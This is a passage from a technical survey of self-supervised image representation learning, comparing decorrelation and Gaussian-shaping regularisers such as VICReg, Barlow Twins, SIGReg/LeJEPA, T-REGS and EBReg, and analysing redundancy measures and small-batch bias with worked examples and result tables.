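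It also applies only to the embeddings and the data used to train the probe. To extend it to the representation and to new data, Garrido and colleagues assumed that linear probes do not overfit, that better embeddings come with better representations, and that a network with a higher rank on one dataset also has a higher rank on others. The last assumption held well in their tests, with correlations above 0.99 between datasets.

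Rank was a useful guide for tuning in practice. Garrido and colleagues used it to choose settings for VICReg, SimCLR and DINO, which, like BYOL, learns from a moving-average teacher. Choosing the network with the highest rank gave ImageNet accuracy within half a point, on average, of choosing with labels. The largest gap was 1.4 points, for SimCLR's temperature. On iNaturalist, choosing VICReg's covariance weight by rank gave 36.89% accuracy, close to the best available 36.96% and better than the 35.63% from choosing by ImageNet accuracy.

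On car models, choosing the covariance weight by rank led to a weight of 16 and an accuracy of 51.1%, almost eight points below the network with a weight of 1. SimCLR's results also contradict the assumption that better embeddings come with better representations. Lowering the temperature from 0.15 to 0.05 raised the embedding's accuracy on car models from 14.0% to 22.8%, but lowered the representation's accuracy from 54.4% to 42.5%.

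*LiDAR* (2023) reports a broader failure. For most of the models it examines, RankMe correlates poorly with accuracy on later tasks. Its explanation is that rank counts all variation in an embedding equally, including variation that comes from the regulariser and has little to do with the content of the inputs.

LiDAR's alternative measure builds on linear discriminant analysis, which compares variation between classes with variation within them. Each image is treated as a class, and its views are the members of that class. Suppose an embedding has two uncorrelated features with variance 1. One has a correlation of 0.9 between views, and the other describes only the random crop. The ordinary effective rank is 2. For the first feature, the variance between images is 0.9 and the variance between views of the same image is 0.1, so the ratio is 9. The ratio for the second feature is 0. The effective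 rank of these ratios is 1 because the crop feature contributes nothing.

In *LiDAR*'s tests, this measure correlates strongly with accuracy for all the models. But it does not measure whether a feature that matches across views is useful. For example, the memorised random points described in the section on Barlow Twins would get a high score on the training images.

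## Does removing correlation remove all redundancy?

Suppose an embedding has two features. The first, $z_1$, takes the values $-\sqrt{1.5}$, 0 and $\sqrt{1.5}$ equally often, and the second is $z_2 = \sqrt2\,(z_1^2-1)$. Both have mean 0 and variance 1, and their covariance is zero, as it was for $x$ and $x^2$ in the previous section. The covariance matrix is therefore the identity, the effective rank is 2, and if the views agree, the Barlow Twins loss is zero. Yet $z_2$ is a function of $z_1$. The embedding takes only three values, (−1.22, 0.71), (0, −1.41) and (1.22, 0.71), which are the corners of an equilateral triangle.

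The harm from this redundancy depends on how a later task uses the features. Suppose the label is 1 when $z_1 = 0$ and 0 otherwise. This label has no correlation with $z_1$, so a linear probe on $z_1$ alone can only predict the label's average. Adding $z_2$ makes the probe exact, and lets it fit any other labelling of the three points too. A small neural network could compute $z_2$ from $z_1$, so it gains nothing from the second feature. The two features together carry $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits, the same as the first alone, whereas two independent features with three values each would carry 3.17 bits. Both the probe and the network lose the information that an independent feature could have provided in place of $z_2$, but the linear probe still benefits from having $z_2$.

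A wide projector may reduce such dependence between pairs of features, as Mialon and colleagues argued, but features can be redundant even when every pair is independent. For example, let $a$ and $b$ be independent and equal to 1 or −1 with equal probability, and let $c = ab$. Any two of these features are independent, but together they determine the third.

### Higher-order redundancy in trained networks

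Zollikofer, Egressy and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Pairwise Correlations*, measured redundancy by how well the other features predict each one. For $d$ features with mean 0 and variance 1, their *linear redundancy* is

$$\mathrm{LR} = 1 - \frac1d\sum_{j=1}^{d}\min_{w}\,\mathbb{E}\big(z_j - w^\top z_{-j}\big)^2 ,$$

where $z_{-j}$ contains all the features except $z_j$. The *non-linear redundancy*, NLR, replaces the weighted sum with a neural network. Both lie between 0 and 1. For the triangle, LR is 0 and NLR is 0.5, since $z_1$ determines $z_2$ but $z_2$ does not reveal the sign of $z_1$. For $a$, $b$ and $ab$, LR is 0 and NLR is 1.

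(Zollikofer and colleagues use a different example, two independent Gaussians $X$ and $Y$ with $Z = (X^2-Y^2)/2$, and give its NLR as 1. But $X$ and $Z$ determine only the size of $Y$, not its sign, so the correct value is 1/3. That is still enough to prove their point that NLR can be positive when LR is zero.)

Linear redundancy (LR) can be large even when the average correlation is tiny. If an embedding consists of 511 independent features and their sum, rescaled to variance 1, every feature is an exact weighted sum of the others. LR is then 1, but the average absolute correlation is only 0.00017. Barlow Twins still penalises this case, because the squared correlations add up to 2, the same as for one copied feature in a two-dimensional embedding. Zollikofer and colleagues proved that LR is zero exactly when all correlations are zero, so any redundancy in a perfectly decorrelated embedding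 must be non-linear.

To remove more than correlation, they built a method called SSLPM around a competition between two networks, an idea from the 1990s. In each batch, the program hides a random half of the embedding's entries, and a predictor tries to reconstruct them from the rest. The encoder and projector learn to make this prediction fail while keeping the invariance term of Barlow Twins low. A linear predictor can exploit only linear redundancy, whereas a deeper one can also exploit non-linear redundancy. All the networks below are ResNet-18s:

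| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow Twins | 92.21% | 70.94% | 80.31% |
| VICReg | 91.71% | 68.23% | 79.56% |
| SSLPM, linear predictor solved exactly | 92.70% | 70.46% | 79.17% |
| SSLPM, one-layer predictor trained by gradient descent | 90.39% | 67.74% | 76.19% |
| SSLPM, three-layer predictor | 86.69% | 47.65% | 64.27% |
| Invariance term only | 77.71% | 34.05% | 50.81% |

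Trying to remove non-linear redundancy lowered accuracy, by 23 points on CIFAR-100. However, the encoders trained against deeper predictors also ended up with more redundancy, evidently because the competition between encoder and predictor had become too hard to optimise, so the lower accuracy does not show that non-linear redundancy is useful. The results for the one-layer predictor trained by gradient descent are more informative. On CIFAR-10, training against it left the least redundancy by every measure, but accuracy was over two points lower than with the exactly solved version.

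Zollikofer and colleagues measured redundancy in the representation, not in the embedding, where the loss applies. When they varied the loss weight in Barlow Twins and in SSLPM with the exact linear predictor, networks with lower linear redundancy (LR) were more accurate, while accuracy seemed to peak at a level of non-linear redundancy (NLR) above zero. Across methods, LR had no clear relation to accuracy on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, but a negative one on ImageNet-100. LR and NLR had a correlation of 0.94 across all the networks, so removing linear redundancy may also remove much of the non-linear redundancy.

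### Why aim for a Gaussian?

Another approach is to specify the whole distribution of the embeddings instead of removing one kind of dependence after another. Balestriero and LeCun (2025) argue in *LeJEPA* that, when the later tasks are not known in advance, the best choice is an isotropic Gaussian, which has the same variance in every direction and fully independent features.

The first part concerns linear probes and requires only equal variances. The uncertainty in a probe's learned coefficients is proportional to the sum of the inverse eigenvalues of the embedding covariance, which is 10.5 when the eigenvalues are 1.9 and 0.1, and 2 when both are 1. This higher uncertainty need not make the probe's predictions worse, because without regularisation they are the same however the features are scaled. With a penalty of 0.1 on large coefficients (in the same units as the eigenvalues), the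 probe loses half of a signal along the weak direction and 5% along the strong one, compared with 9% in either direction when the eigenvalues are equal. Equal variances therefore help with the least favourable task, but not with every task.

The triangle already satisfies this condition, as does any embedding with VICReg's ideal covariance. The Gaussian shape comes from the second part, which concerns probes that average the labels of nearby points. If the embeddings are denser on one side of a query point, more neighbours come from that side and pull the average towards their labels. For neighbours within a small radius $r$ in $K$ dimensions, the error is approximately

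$$\frac{r^2}{K+2}\Big(\nabla\eta^\top\nabla\log p + \tfrac12\Delta\eta\Big),$$

where $p$ is the density of the embeddings and $\eta$ is the function that gives the expected label at each point. Balestriero and LeCun average the square of this error over many possible tasks. The part that depends on the density is then proportional to its *Fisher information*,

$$J(p) = \int \lVert\nabla\log p(z)\rVert^2\,p(z)\,dz ,$$

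which measures how steep the density is. Among all densities with the same total variance, the isotropic Gaussian has the lowest $J$. In two dimensions with unit variances its value is 2. If we replace the triangle's corners with small Gaussian clouds of standard deviation 0.1, $J$ is about 200.

A nearest-neighbour classifier would still work perfectly on those three clouds if each were a class. The theorem rules this out by assuming that labels change smoothly, at the same average rate everywhere and in no preferred direction, regardless of where the embeddings lie. It also requires a smooth density over the whole space and treats the term for the curvature of $\eta$ as independent of $p$. For kernel methods, which weight neighbours by distance, the Gaussian minimises only an upper bound on the error. The result supports the Gaussian as a cautious choice for unknown tasks, but an encoder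 that has already separated the relevant classes may do better with clusters.

### How SIGReg works

Comparing a batch with a Gaussian in hundreds of dimensions is difficult, but comparing it in one dimension is easy. The Cramér–Wold theorem connects the two problems, since two distributions are identical if all their one-dimensional projections are. SIGReg applies this to the embeddings of each view:

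1. The program draws $M$ random directions of length 1, with new ones at every training step. Balestriero and LeCun recommend 1,024.
2. For each direction $a$, it computes the projections $u_b = a^\top z_b$ of all $n$ embeddings.
3. It averages $e^{itu_b}$ over the batch for several values of $t$. The result, $\hat\varphi(t)$, is the empirical *characteristic function*, a Fourier transform of the distribution of the projections. For a standard Gaussian the characteristic function is $e^{-t^2/2}$.
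4. It computes the Epps–Pulley statistic, a test for normality from 1983, approximating the integral with 17 points between −5 and 5:

$$T = n\int \big|\hat\varphi(t)-e^{-t^2/2}\big|^2\,e^{-t^2/2}\,dt .$$

5. It averages $T$ over all directions.

The complete method, *LeJEPA*, minimises $(1-\lambda)$ times the invariance term plus $\lambda$ times SIGReg, with a suggested default of $\lambda = 0.05$. It needs no predictor, stop-gradient or moving-average teacher.

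SIGReg easily distinguishes the triangle from a Gaussian. With 256 samples, $T$ is about 1.1 on average for the Gaussian, but about 9 along the triangle's first feature and 41 along its second.

Other tests have practical drawbacks. Matching a few moments, such as the mean, variance and skewness, leaves many distributions indistinguishable, and higher moments give unstable gradients. Tests based on cumulative distributions need sorting, which is awkward across several processors. Balestriero and LeCun also show that SIGReg becomes a form of VICReg when it uses the test $\text{mean}^2 + (\text{standard deviation}-1)^2$ with a large number of directions, because it then requires only zero mean and identity covariance, which the triangle has.

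### What random projections can miss

In a wide embedding, SIGReg may in practice check little more than VICReg does. Suppose 512 features consist of 256 independent pairs, each distributed like the triangle, so that the second feature in each pair is a function of the first. A random projection is a weighted sum over all 256 pairs, and sums of many independent terms are nearly Gaussian. The projection's excess kurtosis, a measure of shape that is zero for a Gaussian, is about −0.01, while the sampling error with 256 samples is about ±0.3. The projections also have the correct variance, so SIGReg can barely detect the redundancy from a single batch.

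Balestriero and LeCun address this question both theoretically and experimentally. If the projections match along $M$ directions, their theorem bounds the remaining error by a quantity that shrinks as $M^{-2\alpha/(K-1)}$, where $K$ is the dimension and $\alpha$ measures the smoothness of the distribution. The bound shrinks quickly only if $\alpha$ is comparable to $K$. For $K = 512$ and $\alpha = 10$, doubling the number of directions lowers it by less than 3%.

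Small signals from new random directions at each step can add up over training when the points move freely. Balestriero and LeCun placed 100 points in 1,024 dimensions, Gaussian except for two coordinates that formed an X with identity covariance. With only ten new directions per step, gradient descent on SIGReg spread the X into a rounder cloud. Training a network differs because its weights also have to satisfy the invariance term, and each step uses different images.

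SIGReg takes little compute. Computing VICReg's covariance matrix takes on the order of $nd^2$ operations for $n$ samples and $d$ dimensions, whereas projecting onto $M$ directions takes on the order of $ndM$. With 8,192 dimensions and 1,024 directions, that is one-eighth as many. On a V100, an older GPU, SIGReg with 512 directions took 0.47 milliseconds for 512 samples and 26 milliseconds for 32,768.

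### LeJEPA against its rivals

LeJEPA reached 79% on ImageNet with a linear probe on a large vision transformer, ViT-H. Balestriero and LeCun also compared it with I-JEPA on eight other image datasets. The table gives average accuracy for different numbers of labelled examples per class:

| Model | Parameters | Training passes | 1 example | 10 examples | All examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeJEPA, ViT-L | 304 million | 100 | 29.55% | 60.95% | 79.48% |
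| LeJEPA, ConvNeXt V2 | 660 million | 100 | 31.58% | 60.70% | 77.56% |
| I-JEPA, ViT-H | 632 million | 300 | 30.20% | 60.51% | 78.50% |
| I-JEPA with random positions (STOP) | 632 million | 300 | 32.05% | 62.92% | 80.70% |

The improved I-JEPA in the last row has the best average in every column, although Balestriero and LeCun write that LeJEPA consistently outperforms I-JEPA. LeJEPA is stronger on textures, flowers and food, and weaker on CIFAR and pets. Its advantage is efficiency, since its ViT-L roughly matches the original I-JEPA with half the parameters and a third of the training passes.

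LeJEPA also works on small, specialised datasets. After training on about 11,000 galaxy images, a ResNet-34 identified galaxy types with 78.17% accuracy using a linear probe, compared with 71.38% for DINOv3 and 67.62% for DINOv2, two leading models trained on large collections of natural images. This is better evidence for training on the right kind of data than for SIGReg, because the comparison did not include VICReg or Barlow Twins trained on the same galaxy images. On CIFAR-100, where natural images are the right kind of training data, LeJEPA networks trained only on that dataset reached at most 70.44%, far below the 86.93% of a large pretrained I-JEPA.

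LeJEPA's training loss tracks network quality better than the losses in earlier sections, some of which were lowest for the worst networks. Its rank correlation with accuracy was about 85%, and dividing the loss by $\lambda^{0.4}$ raised this to nearly 99%. Practitioners could therefore use the loss to choose settings without labels.

The best direct comparison of SIGReg with VICReg is the CIFAR-10 search by Terver and colleagues. SIGReg's average lead was much larger than its lead when only the best network from each method was compared, which suggests that its main benefit is easier tuning.

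### Repairing the gradient near collapse

SIGReg's gradients are bounded, so a few extreme embeddings cannot destabilise training. However, the gradients become weak near complete collapse. If all the projections $u_b$ are close to zero, the statistic $T$ pushes each one outwards with a force of about $3.2\,u_b$, which fades as the embeddings shrink. Whether the embeddings recover then depends on the loss weight, as it does with a hinge on the variance in VICReg. This may be why SIGReg performed so poorly in Terver and colleagues' search when its weight was too small.

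VISReg, by Wu and colleagues, fixes this weakness with the standard-deviation term described in the section on VICReg. Like VICReg, it works well near collapse, and it keeps SIGReg's control over the shape of the distribution.

### Matching the lengths of the embeddings

Kuang, Dagade and colleagues (2026), in *Radial-VCReg*, keep VICReg's penalties and add one on the length, or norm, of each embedding. The norms of a standard Gaussian in $d$ dimensions follow a *chi distribution*. For 512 dimensions, they lie close to $\sqrt{512} \approx 22.6$, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. The added penalty for norms $r_b = \lVert z_b\rVert$ is

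$$\frac{\beta_1}{n}\sum_b\Big(\tfrac12 r_b^2 - (d-1)\log r_b\Big) - \beta_2\,\hat H(r) .$$

The first term is lowest at $r_b = \sqrt{d-1}$. The second decreases as the estimated entropy of the norms, $\hat H$, increases. This estimate is computed from the gaps between the sorted norms. If both weights are 1, the sum estimates, up to a constant, how far the distribution of norms is from a chi distribution.

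This penalty detects the triangle, whose corners are all at distance $\sqrt2$ from the origin. But a distribution can have the right norms without being Gaussian. Moving the triangle's points in and out along their three directions could correct the norms, but the points would still lie on three rays. Kuang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and prove that whitening and then correcting the norms turns more distributions into Gaussians than whitening alone. On an X-shaped distribution with identity covariance, VICReg's penalties left the points in place, while adding the norm penalty spread them into a round cloud.

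The gain on real images shrank as the embedding got wider. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, the extra term raised VICReg's accuracy from 64.23% to 65.99% at 512 dimensions, but only from 67.99% to 68.25% at 2,048. On ImageNet-10, a ten-class subset, the gain was 1.5 points at 512 dimensions and zero at 8,192. The gain shrank for different reasons on the two datasets. On CIFAR-100, widening the projector raised VICReg's accuracy by almost four points, more than the extra term did. On ImageNet-10, widening it hardly helped VICReg, while Radial-VICReg's accuracy fell from 94.73% to 93.33%.

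### Spreading points with a spanning tree

A *minimum spanning tree* is the shortest set of lines that connects a group of points. *T-REGS* (Mordacq, Loiseaux and colleagues, 2025) maximises the length of this tree, which pushes each embedding away from the neighbours it is connected to. A second penalty keeps the embeddings close to a sphere, because otherwise they could move outwards and lengthen the tree indefinitely.

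This addresses a weakness of covariance penalties, which allow many embeddings to gather at a few points. With 256 samples at the triangle's corners, the tree is only as long as two sides of the triangle, or 4.9, because lines between identical points have no length. If the same samples are spread evenly around the circle through the corners, the length is 8.9. The covariance matrix is the identity in both cases, apart from a slight imbalance at the corners because 256 is not divisible by three.

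Mordacq and colleagues proved that with at most $d+1$ points, the tree is longest when all points are equally far apart. With many points, the optimal arrangement approaches a uniform distribution over the sphere. In their tests, a training step using the tree took 0.20 seconds, compared with 0.23 for VICReg and 0.22 for SimCLR.

However, T-REGS is sensitive to its loss weights. After 50 passes through ImageNet, accuracy ranged from 25.7% to 66.1% among the settings that did not collapse. With the chosen weights and 100 passes, T-REGS reached 68.8%, above VICReg (68.3%) and Barlow Twins (67.7%) but below INTL, the spectral method of Weng and colleagues (69.5%). Most of the other methods' figures came from an earlier publication, and the batch sizes differed. Adding the tree penalty to Barlow Twins improved its accuracy by only 0.1 points on ImageNet and 0.7 on ImageNet-100.

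### Learning which way to spread

The methods above all specify some property of the final distribution. Kappiyath, Sreelatha and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Supervised Collapse Prevention with Score-Based Entropy Maximization*, instead train a second network to estimate where the embeddings are dense, and move them away from there. Their method, EBReg, borrows from diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step:

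1. The program normalises the embeddings $h$, which fixes their overall scale, and adds Gaussian noise $\sigma\epsilon$ to get $\tilde h$.
2. A small network learns to predict the noise from $\tilde h$. Dividing its prediction by $-\sigma$ gives an estimate of the *score*, $s(\tilde h) = \nabla\log p_\sigma(\tilde h)$, which points towards denser regions.
3. The encoder and projector minimise the invariance term plus $\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[s(\tilde h)^\top\tilde h]$, with a stop-gradient on the score.

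If the score estimate is exact, the added term has the same gradient as the negative entropy of the noisy embeddings, so minimising it raises their entropy directly. The derivation of VICReg by Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues instead replaces the entropy with an upper bound that depends only on the covariance. The noise is necessary because embeddings on a lower-dimensional surface have no density in the full space, so their entropy is not well defined.

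EBReg's final distribution depends on how the scale is fixed. Fixing the mean at zero and the total variance leads to an isotropic Gaussian, as in SIGReg. Fixing the length of every embedding leads to a uniform distribution on a sphere, which is also the ideal of contrastive learning. In a Gaussian direction with variance $v$ and noise level $\sigma$, the exact score pushes an embedding outwards in proportion to $z/(v+\sigma^2)$, so the push fades as the direction's standard deviation falls below $\sigma$.

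With a ViT-L, EBReg reached 75.57% on ImageNet, which Kappiyath and colleagues describe as comparable to VICReg and LeJEPA in the same set-up. After training, the score network can also help with corrupted images by guiding small adjustments to the encoder that move their embeddings back towards familiar regions. This improved accuracy on ImageNet-C, a set of blurred, noisy and otherwise damaged photographs, by about 5% in relative terms.

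The direct comparisons with VICReg give an idea of how much these additions matter:

| Method | Dataset | VICReg | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIGReg | CIFAR-10 | 90.12% | 91.02% |
| Radial-VICReg, 512 dimensions | CIFAR-100 | 64.23% | 65.99% |
| Radial-VICReg, 2,048 dimensions | CIFAR-100 | 67.99% | 68.25% |
| T-REGS | ImageNet-100 | 79.4% | 80.3% |
| T-REGS | ImageNet | 68.3% | 68.8% |

All the gains are below two points. Garrido and colleagues raised SimCLR by 2.3 points through better tuning alone, so these gains are weak evidence that the redundancy VICReg leaves does much harm.

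### Should embeddings fill every direction?

*UR-JEPA* (2026) raises the more basic objection that data lie near a low-dimensional surface, so filling every direction is the wrong target. Suppose the images in a dataset differ only in the angle of an object. A smooth encoder maps them to a curve, and points on a curve cannot follow a Gaussian distribution in 512 dimensions. Pushing the embeddings towards that distribution could force the network to fill the remaining directions with accidental details, such as the random crop.

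A defender of the Gaussian can reply that a curve may use every direction without containing anything except $\theta$. For example, consider the embedding

$$z(\theta) = \sqrt2\,(\cos\theta,\ \sin\theta,\ \cos2\theta,\ \sin2\theta,\ \dots,\ \cos256\theta,\ \sin256\theta).$$

If all angles are equally common, its 512 features have mean 0, variance 1 and no correlation. Nearly all its random projections are close to Gaussian, so SIGReg would penalize it little. The features are highly redundant, since they all depend on one number, but this redundancy is useful because a linear probe can combine them to fit almost any smooth function of the angle, just as $z_2$ helped the linear reader of the triangle. Because the loss acts on the embedding, the projector can do much of this folding and leave the representation simpler.

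This reply is limited because the last features are extremely sensitive to small changes in angle. The sign of $\cos256\theta$ reverses when the angle changes by 0.7 degrees. If the two views differ by that much, the invariance term penalises the feature heavily, and making the views agree conflicts with filling the space. The objection is therefore strongest when the embedding has many more dimensions than the data can fill with features on which the views agree.

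The simplest remedy is a narrower embedding, and LeJEPA's results support it. A ViT-L on ImageNet was 0.8 to 1.6 points more accurate with a 64-dimensional embedding than with a 1,024-dimensional one, depending on the other settings. VICReg, however, gained accuracy as its embedding widened, up to 16,384 dimensions. A Gaussian target may suit a small embedding better because the data have enough variety to fill it.

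## How large a batch do the regularisers need?

VICReg was most accurate with 16,384 embedding dimensions, but its default batch has only 2,048 samples. That many dimensions cannot all vary independently across so few samples, so no network can bring the covariance penalty to zero within one batch while every dimension keeps its full variance. Yet both VICReg and Barlow Twins lose little accuracy even with 256 samples.

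### The arithmetic limit

The covariance matrix of $n$ samples has rank at most $n-1$, because the deviations from the batch mean add up to zero and so span at most $n-1$ directions. With 256 samples and 8,192 dimensions, at least 7,937 eigenvalues are zero whatever the network outputs.

This puts a floor under the decorrelation penalty. Suppose the two views coincide and each of the $d$ features has variance 1. The eigenvalues $\lambda_k$ of the correlation matrix then add up to $d$, and their squares add up to the sum of all squared entries. With at most $n-1$ non-zero eigenvalues, the sum of squares is smallest when these are all equal:

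$$\sum_{i,j}\mathcal{C}_{ij}^2 = \sum_k\lambda_k^2 \;\ge\; \frac{\big(\sum_k\lambda_k\big)^2}{n-1} = \frac{d^2}{n-1} .$$

The diagonal entries are all 1 and contribute $d$, which leaves

$$\sum_i\sum_{j\neq i}\mathcal{C}_{ij}^2 \;\ge\; \frac{d^2}{n-1} - d .$$

For $d = 8{,}192$, the floor is about 255,000 with 256 samples and 24,600 with 2,048, and it reaches zero only at 8,193 samples. With just two samples, the centred batch lies on a line, so any two features have a correlation of 1 or −1, and every network's features appear completely redundant.

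Most of the floor is sampling noise. In a batch of $n$ samples, the squared correlation between two independent features averages $1/(n-1)$. Over all pairs of 8,192 independent features, this adds up to about 263,000 with 256 samples, only 3% above the floor, which is the lowest penalty the batch allows. In Barlow Twins, with $\lambda = 0.005$, that penalty adds about 1,300 to the loss, compared with 335,500 if all the features are copies of one.

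In VICReg the floor also affects the size of the embeddings. If every feature has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the views agree, the lowest possible loss with 256 samples is roughly

$$25\,(1-\sigma) + 62\,\sigma^4 .$$

At a standard deviation of $\sigma = 1$, the penalty is 62, well above the 24.75 of complete collapse. Its minimum is 16.3, at $\sigma \approx 0.46$. With 2,048 samples, the penalty at $\sigma = 1$ falls to 6, and the minimum moves to $\sigma = 1$. Small batches should therefore make VICReg's embeddings shrink, but not collapse completely.

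### Accuracy at different batch sizes

Bardes and colleagues trained VICReg with six batch sizes, for 100 passes through ImageNet each time. The floor in the table is for 8,192 features with variance 1:

| Batch size | Floor | Weight updates | Base learning rate | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 520,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.8 | 67.3% |
| 256 | 255,000 | 500,000 | 0.5 | 67.9% |
| 512 | 123,000 | 250,000 | 0.4 | 68.2% |
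| 1,024 | 57,400 | 125,000 | 0.3 | 68.3% |
| 2,048 | 24,600 | 63,000 | 0.3 | 68.6% |
| 4,096 | 8,200 | 31,000 | 0.3 | 67.8% |

Cutting the batch from 2,048 samples to 128 multiplies the floor by 21 but lowers accuracy by only 1.3 points. Accuracy also falls at 4,096, where the floor is lowest, so something other than the quality of the batch statistics must also affect it. One candidate is the number of weight updates, which halves when the batch size doubles.

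Bardes and colleagues searched for the best base learning rate at each batch size, and their code multiplied that rate by the batch size divided by 256. The table therefore shows what small batches can achieve after retuning. Reducing the batch size without changing the other settings may lose more accuracy.

Zbontar and colleagues also retuned the learning rate for each batch size. Barlow Twins performed best at a batch size of 1,024, reaching 71.7% accuracy after 300 epochs, and lost almost no accuracy at 256. SimCLR loses about four points at 256 from its best result, 67.1% at 4,096. The comparison puts SimCLR at a disadvantage, because its figures come from the original SimCLR paper, and later work gained more than two points by tuning it better.

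A narrower embedding would avoid the rank limit, but it reduces accuracy far more than the limit does. VICReg scored 67.9% with a batch of 256 samples and a projector 8,192 wide, even though full decorrelation within a batch is impossible at those sizes. It scored 55.9% with a batch of 2,048 samples and a projector 256 wide, which make full decorrelation possible.

### Why a small batch exaggerates correlation

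*Spectral Ghost in Representation Learning* analyses the error that small batches introduce. Take two features $x$ and $y$ with known means of zero and true covariance $c$. A batch of $B$ samples gives the estimate $\hat c$, the average of the products $x_by_b$. This estimate is unbiased, but the penalty uses its square. The mean of a square equals the square of the mean plus the variance, so

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat c^2] = c^2 + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(xy)}{B}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(xy) = \mathbb{E}[x^2y^2] - c^2 .$$

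For example, let $x$ and $y$ be independent and equal to 1 or −1 with equal probability, so their true covariance is 0. In a batch of two, the average of their product is 1 a quarter of the time, −1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. The expected square of that average is one half, which is $1/B$.

The extra term depends on the fourth moment $\mathbb{E}[x^2y^2]$, so it differs between networks and can change which one the penalty favours. The moment is 1 for independent features with variance 1, but only 0.5 for the triangle in the previous section, whose second feature is a function of the first. It is 2 if we take the independent features of the example, move a random half of the samples to the origin and move the rest outwards by a factor of $\sqrt2$. All three embeddings have the identity as their covariance matrix, so a covariance penalty over the whole dataset would be zero for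 each. The average penalty over small batches, however, is lowest for the triangle, the most redundant of the three.

Standardisation adds another error in Barlow Twins because it divides one batch average by another, and the average of a ratio differs from the ratio of the averages. This error is also of order $1/B$, but it can be small. For a Gaussian feature with a correlation of 0.9 between views, the formula in *Spectral Ghost in Representation Learning* gives a total bias of about $0.07/B$ in the invariance term. With 256 samples, that is 0.0003 on a true value of 0.01. Chance correlations between independent features add far more, about 0.16 per row of the matrix even after multiplying by $\lambda$.

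### Removing the bias

The error in the square comes from multiplying each sample by itself. Writing $p_b = x_by_b$, we have

$$\hat c^2 = \frac{1}{B^2}\sum_{a}\sum_{b}p_ap_b .$$

The average of $p_ap_b$ is $c^2$, as it should be, when $a$ and $b$ are different samples, but $\mathbb{E}[x^2y^2]$ when they are the same sample. A *U-statistic* leaves out the terms with $a = b$ and divides by $B(B-1)$ instead of $B^2$. In the batch of two, this leaves only $p_1p_2$, which is equally likely to be 1 or −1, so its average is 0, the correct value.

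*Spectral Ghost in Representation Learning* applies this to a version of VICReg that replaces the hinge with a squared penalty on the distance between the covariance matrix and the identity. The resulting penalty in *Unbiased VICReg* is

$$\frac{1}{B(B-1)}\sum_{a\neq b}(z_a^\top z_b)^2 - \frac{2}{B}\sum_b\lVert z_b\rVert^2 + d .$$

On average, this estimate and its gradient are exact for any batch of at least two samples, provided that the features have mean zero. The first sum compares different samples, as a contrastive loss does. This reduces computation in small batches, since comparing 256 samples takes about a thirtieth of the work of comparing 8,192 dimensions.

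An unbiased penalty can still be very noisy. If the embeddings in a batch are all perpendicular to one another, which is easy for 256 samples in 8,192 dimensions, lengthening them lowers this penalty without limit, even below zero. It stays above zero only when averaged over many batches, whereas the usual biased penalty is never negative in any batch.

A U-statistic cannot remove the bias from VICReg's original variance term, which contains a square root and a hinge, or from the standardisation in Barlow Twins. Neither is a polynomial in averages over the data, so no sum over distinct samples gives the right value on average. For VICReg, these errors are small at the usual batch sizes. In a batch of 256, the standard deviation of a Gaussian feature is underestimated by 0.1% on average. The hinge has a larger error because it counts only shortfalls. For a feature whose true standard deviation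 is 1, it averages about 0.018 instead of 0, which pushes the standard deviation slightly above the threshold.

The nearest experimental test of an unbiased loss comes from Chapman and colleagues, who derived theirs differently. They estimate a covariance matrix from each of two independent batches and multiply corresponding entries of the two matrices instead of squaring the entries of one, so no sample is paired with itself. They tested this loss on Deep CCA, which uses neural networks for canonical correlation analysis. Earlier versions that estimated everything from one batch needed batches much larger than the representation's dimension. The unbiased loss gave higher correlations on held-out data and allowed smaller batches.

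For self-supervised learning on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, their loss roughly matched VICReg and Barlow Twins without any weights to tune. This result shows that an unbiased loss can work well for images, but it does not isolate the effect of the bias, because the loss also differs from VICReg in other ways.

### Why small batches work anyway

*Spectral Ghost in Representation Learning* concludes that Barlow Twins and VICReg need large batches, whereas SimCLR's loss is consistent at any batch size. The experiments suggest the opposite, at least down to 128 samples, because SimCLR is the method that loses four points. SimCLR's loss has no bias of this kind, but using fewer negatives changes what it optimises unless the network can represent the data perfectly.

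A closer look at the bias suggests why it does so little harm. Adding up the formula for one covariance over all pairs of features, including each feature with itself, gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\hat\Sigma\rVert_F^2 = \Big(1-\frac1B\Big)\lVert\Sigma\rVert_F^2 + \frac1B\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert z\rVert^4 ,$$

where $\Sigma$ is the true covariance matrix and $\hat\Sigma$ the batch estimate. The true penalty survives almost unchanged, multiplied by 255/256 in a batch of 256. The added term depends only on the lengths of the embeddings. It pulls every embedding towards the origin, and the longest ones most strongly, but it does not favour one direction over another. VICReg leaves out the diagonal, which changes little in a wide embedding.

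The same pull appears in the gradient. Tao and colleagues derived the gradient of VICReg's covariance term for feature $k$ of one sample, which is proportional to $\sum_{j\neq k}C_{kj}z_j$ if the features are centred. Each covariance $C_{kj}$ contains a contribution $z_kz_j/(n-1)$ from the sample itself, and these contributions add up to

$$\frac{z_k}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq k}z_j^2 .$$

This always has the same sign as $z_k$, so gradient descent moves the feature towards zero. The contributions of the other samples vary in sign from batch to batch if the features are truly uncorrelated.

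Averaging over many training steps can therefore cancel the chance correlations but not the inward pull. Suppose two features have a true correlation of 0.03. In a batch of 256, the estimate has a typical error of 0.06, so one batch gives almost no evidence of whether they are correlated. Over 100 batches, the average has a typical error of 0.006, which is small enough to detect the correlation. Each batch also varies along a different set of at most 255 directions, and together the batches cover the whole space. Averaging works as long as the learning rate is low enough that the network changes little over those steps, which is consistent with the need to retune the learning rate.

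Longer training does not remove the inward pull, but the pull mostly changes the scale of the embeddings. Barlow Twins undoes this change by standardising, and VICReg's variance term resists it. Scaling the embeddings uniformly removes no information from the representation. The pull may help, since it works against solutions whose embeddings have very unequal lengths, such as the one in the section on Barlow Twins that maps three images far from the origin and all the others to the origin.

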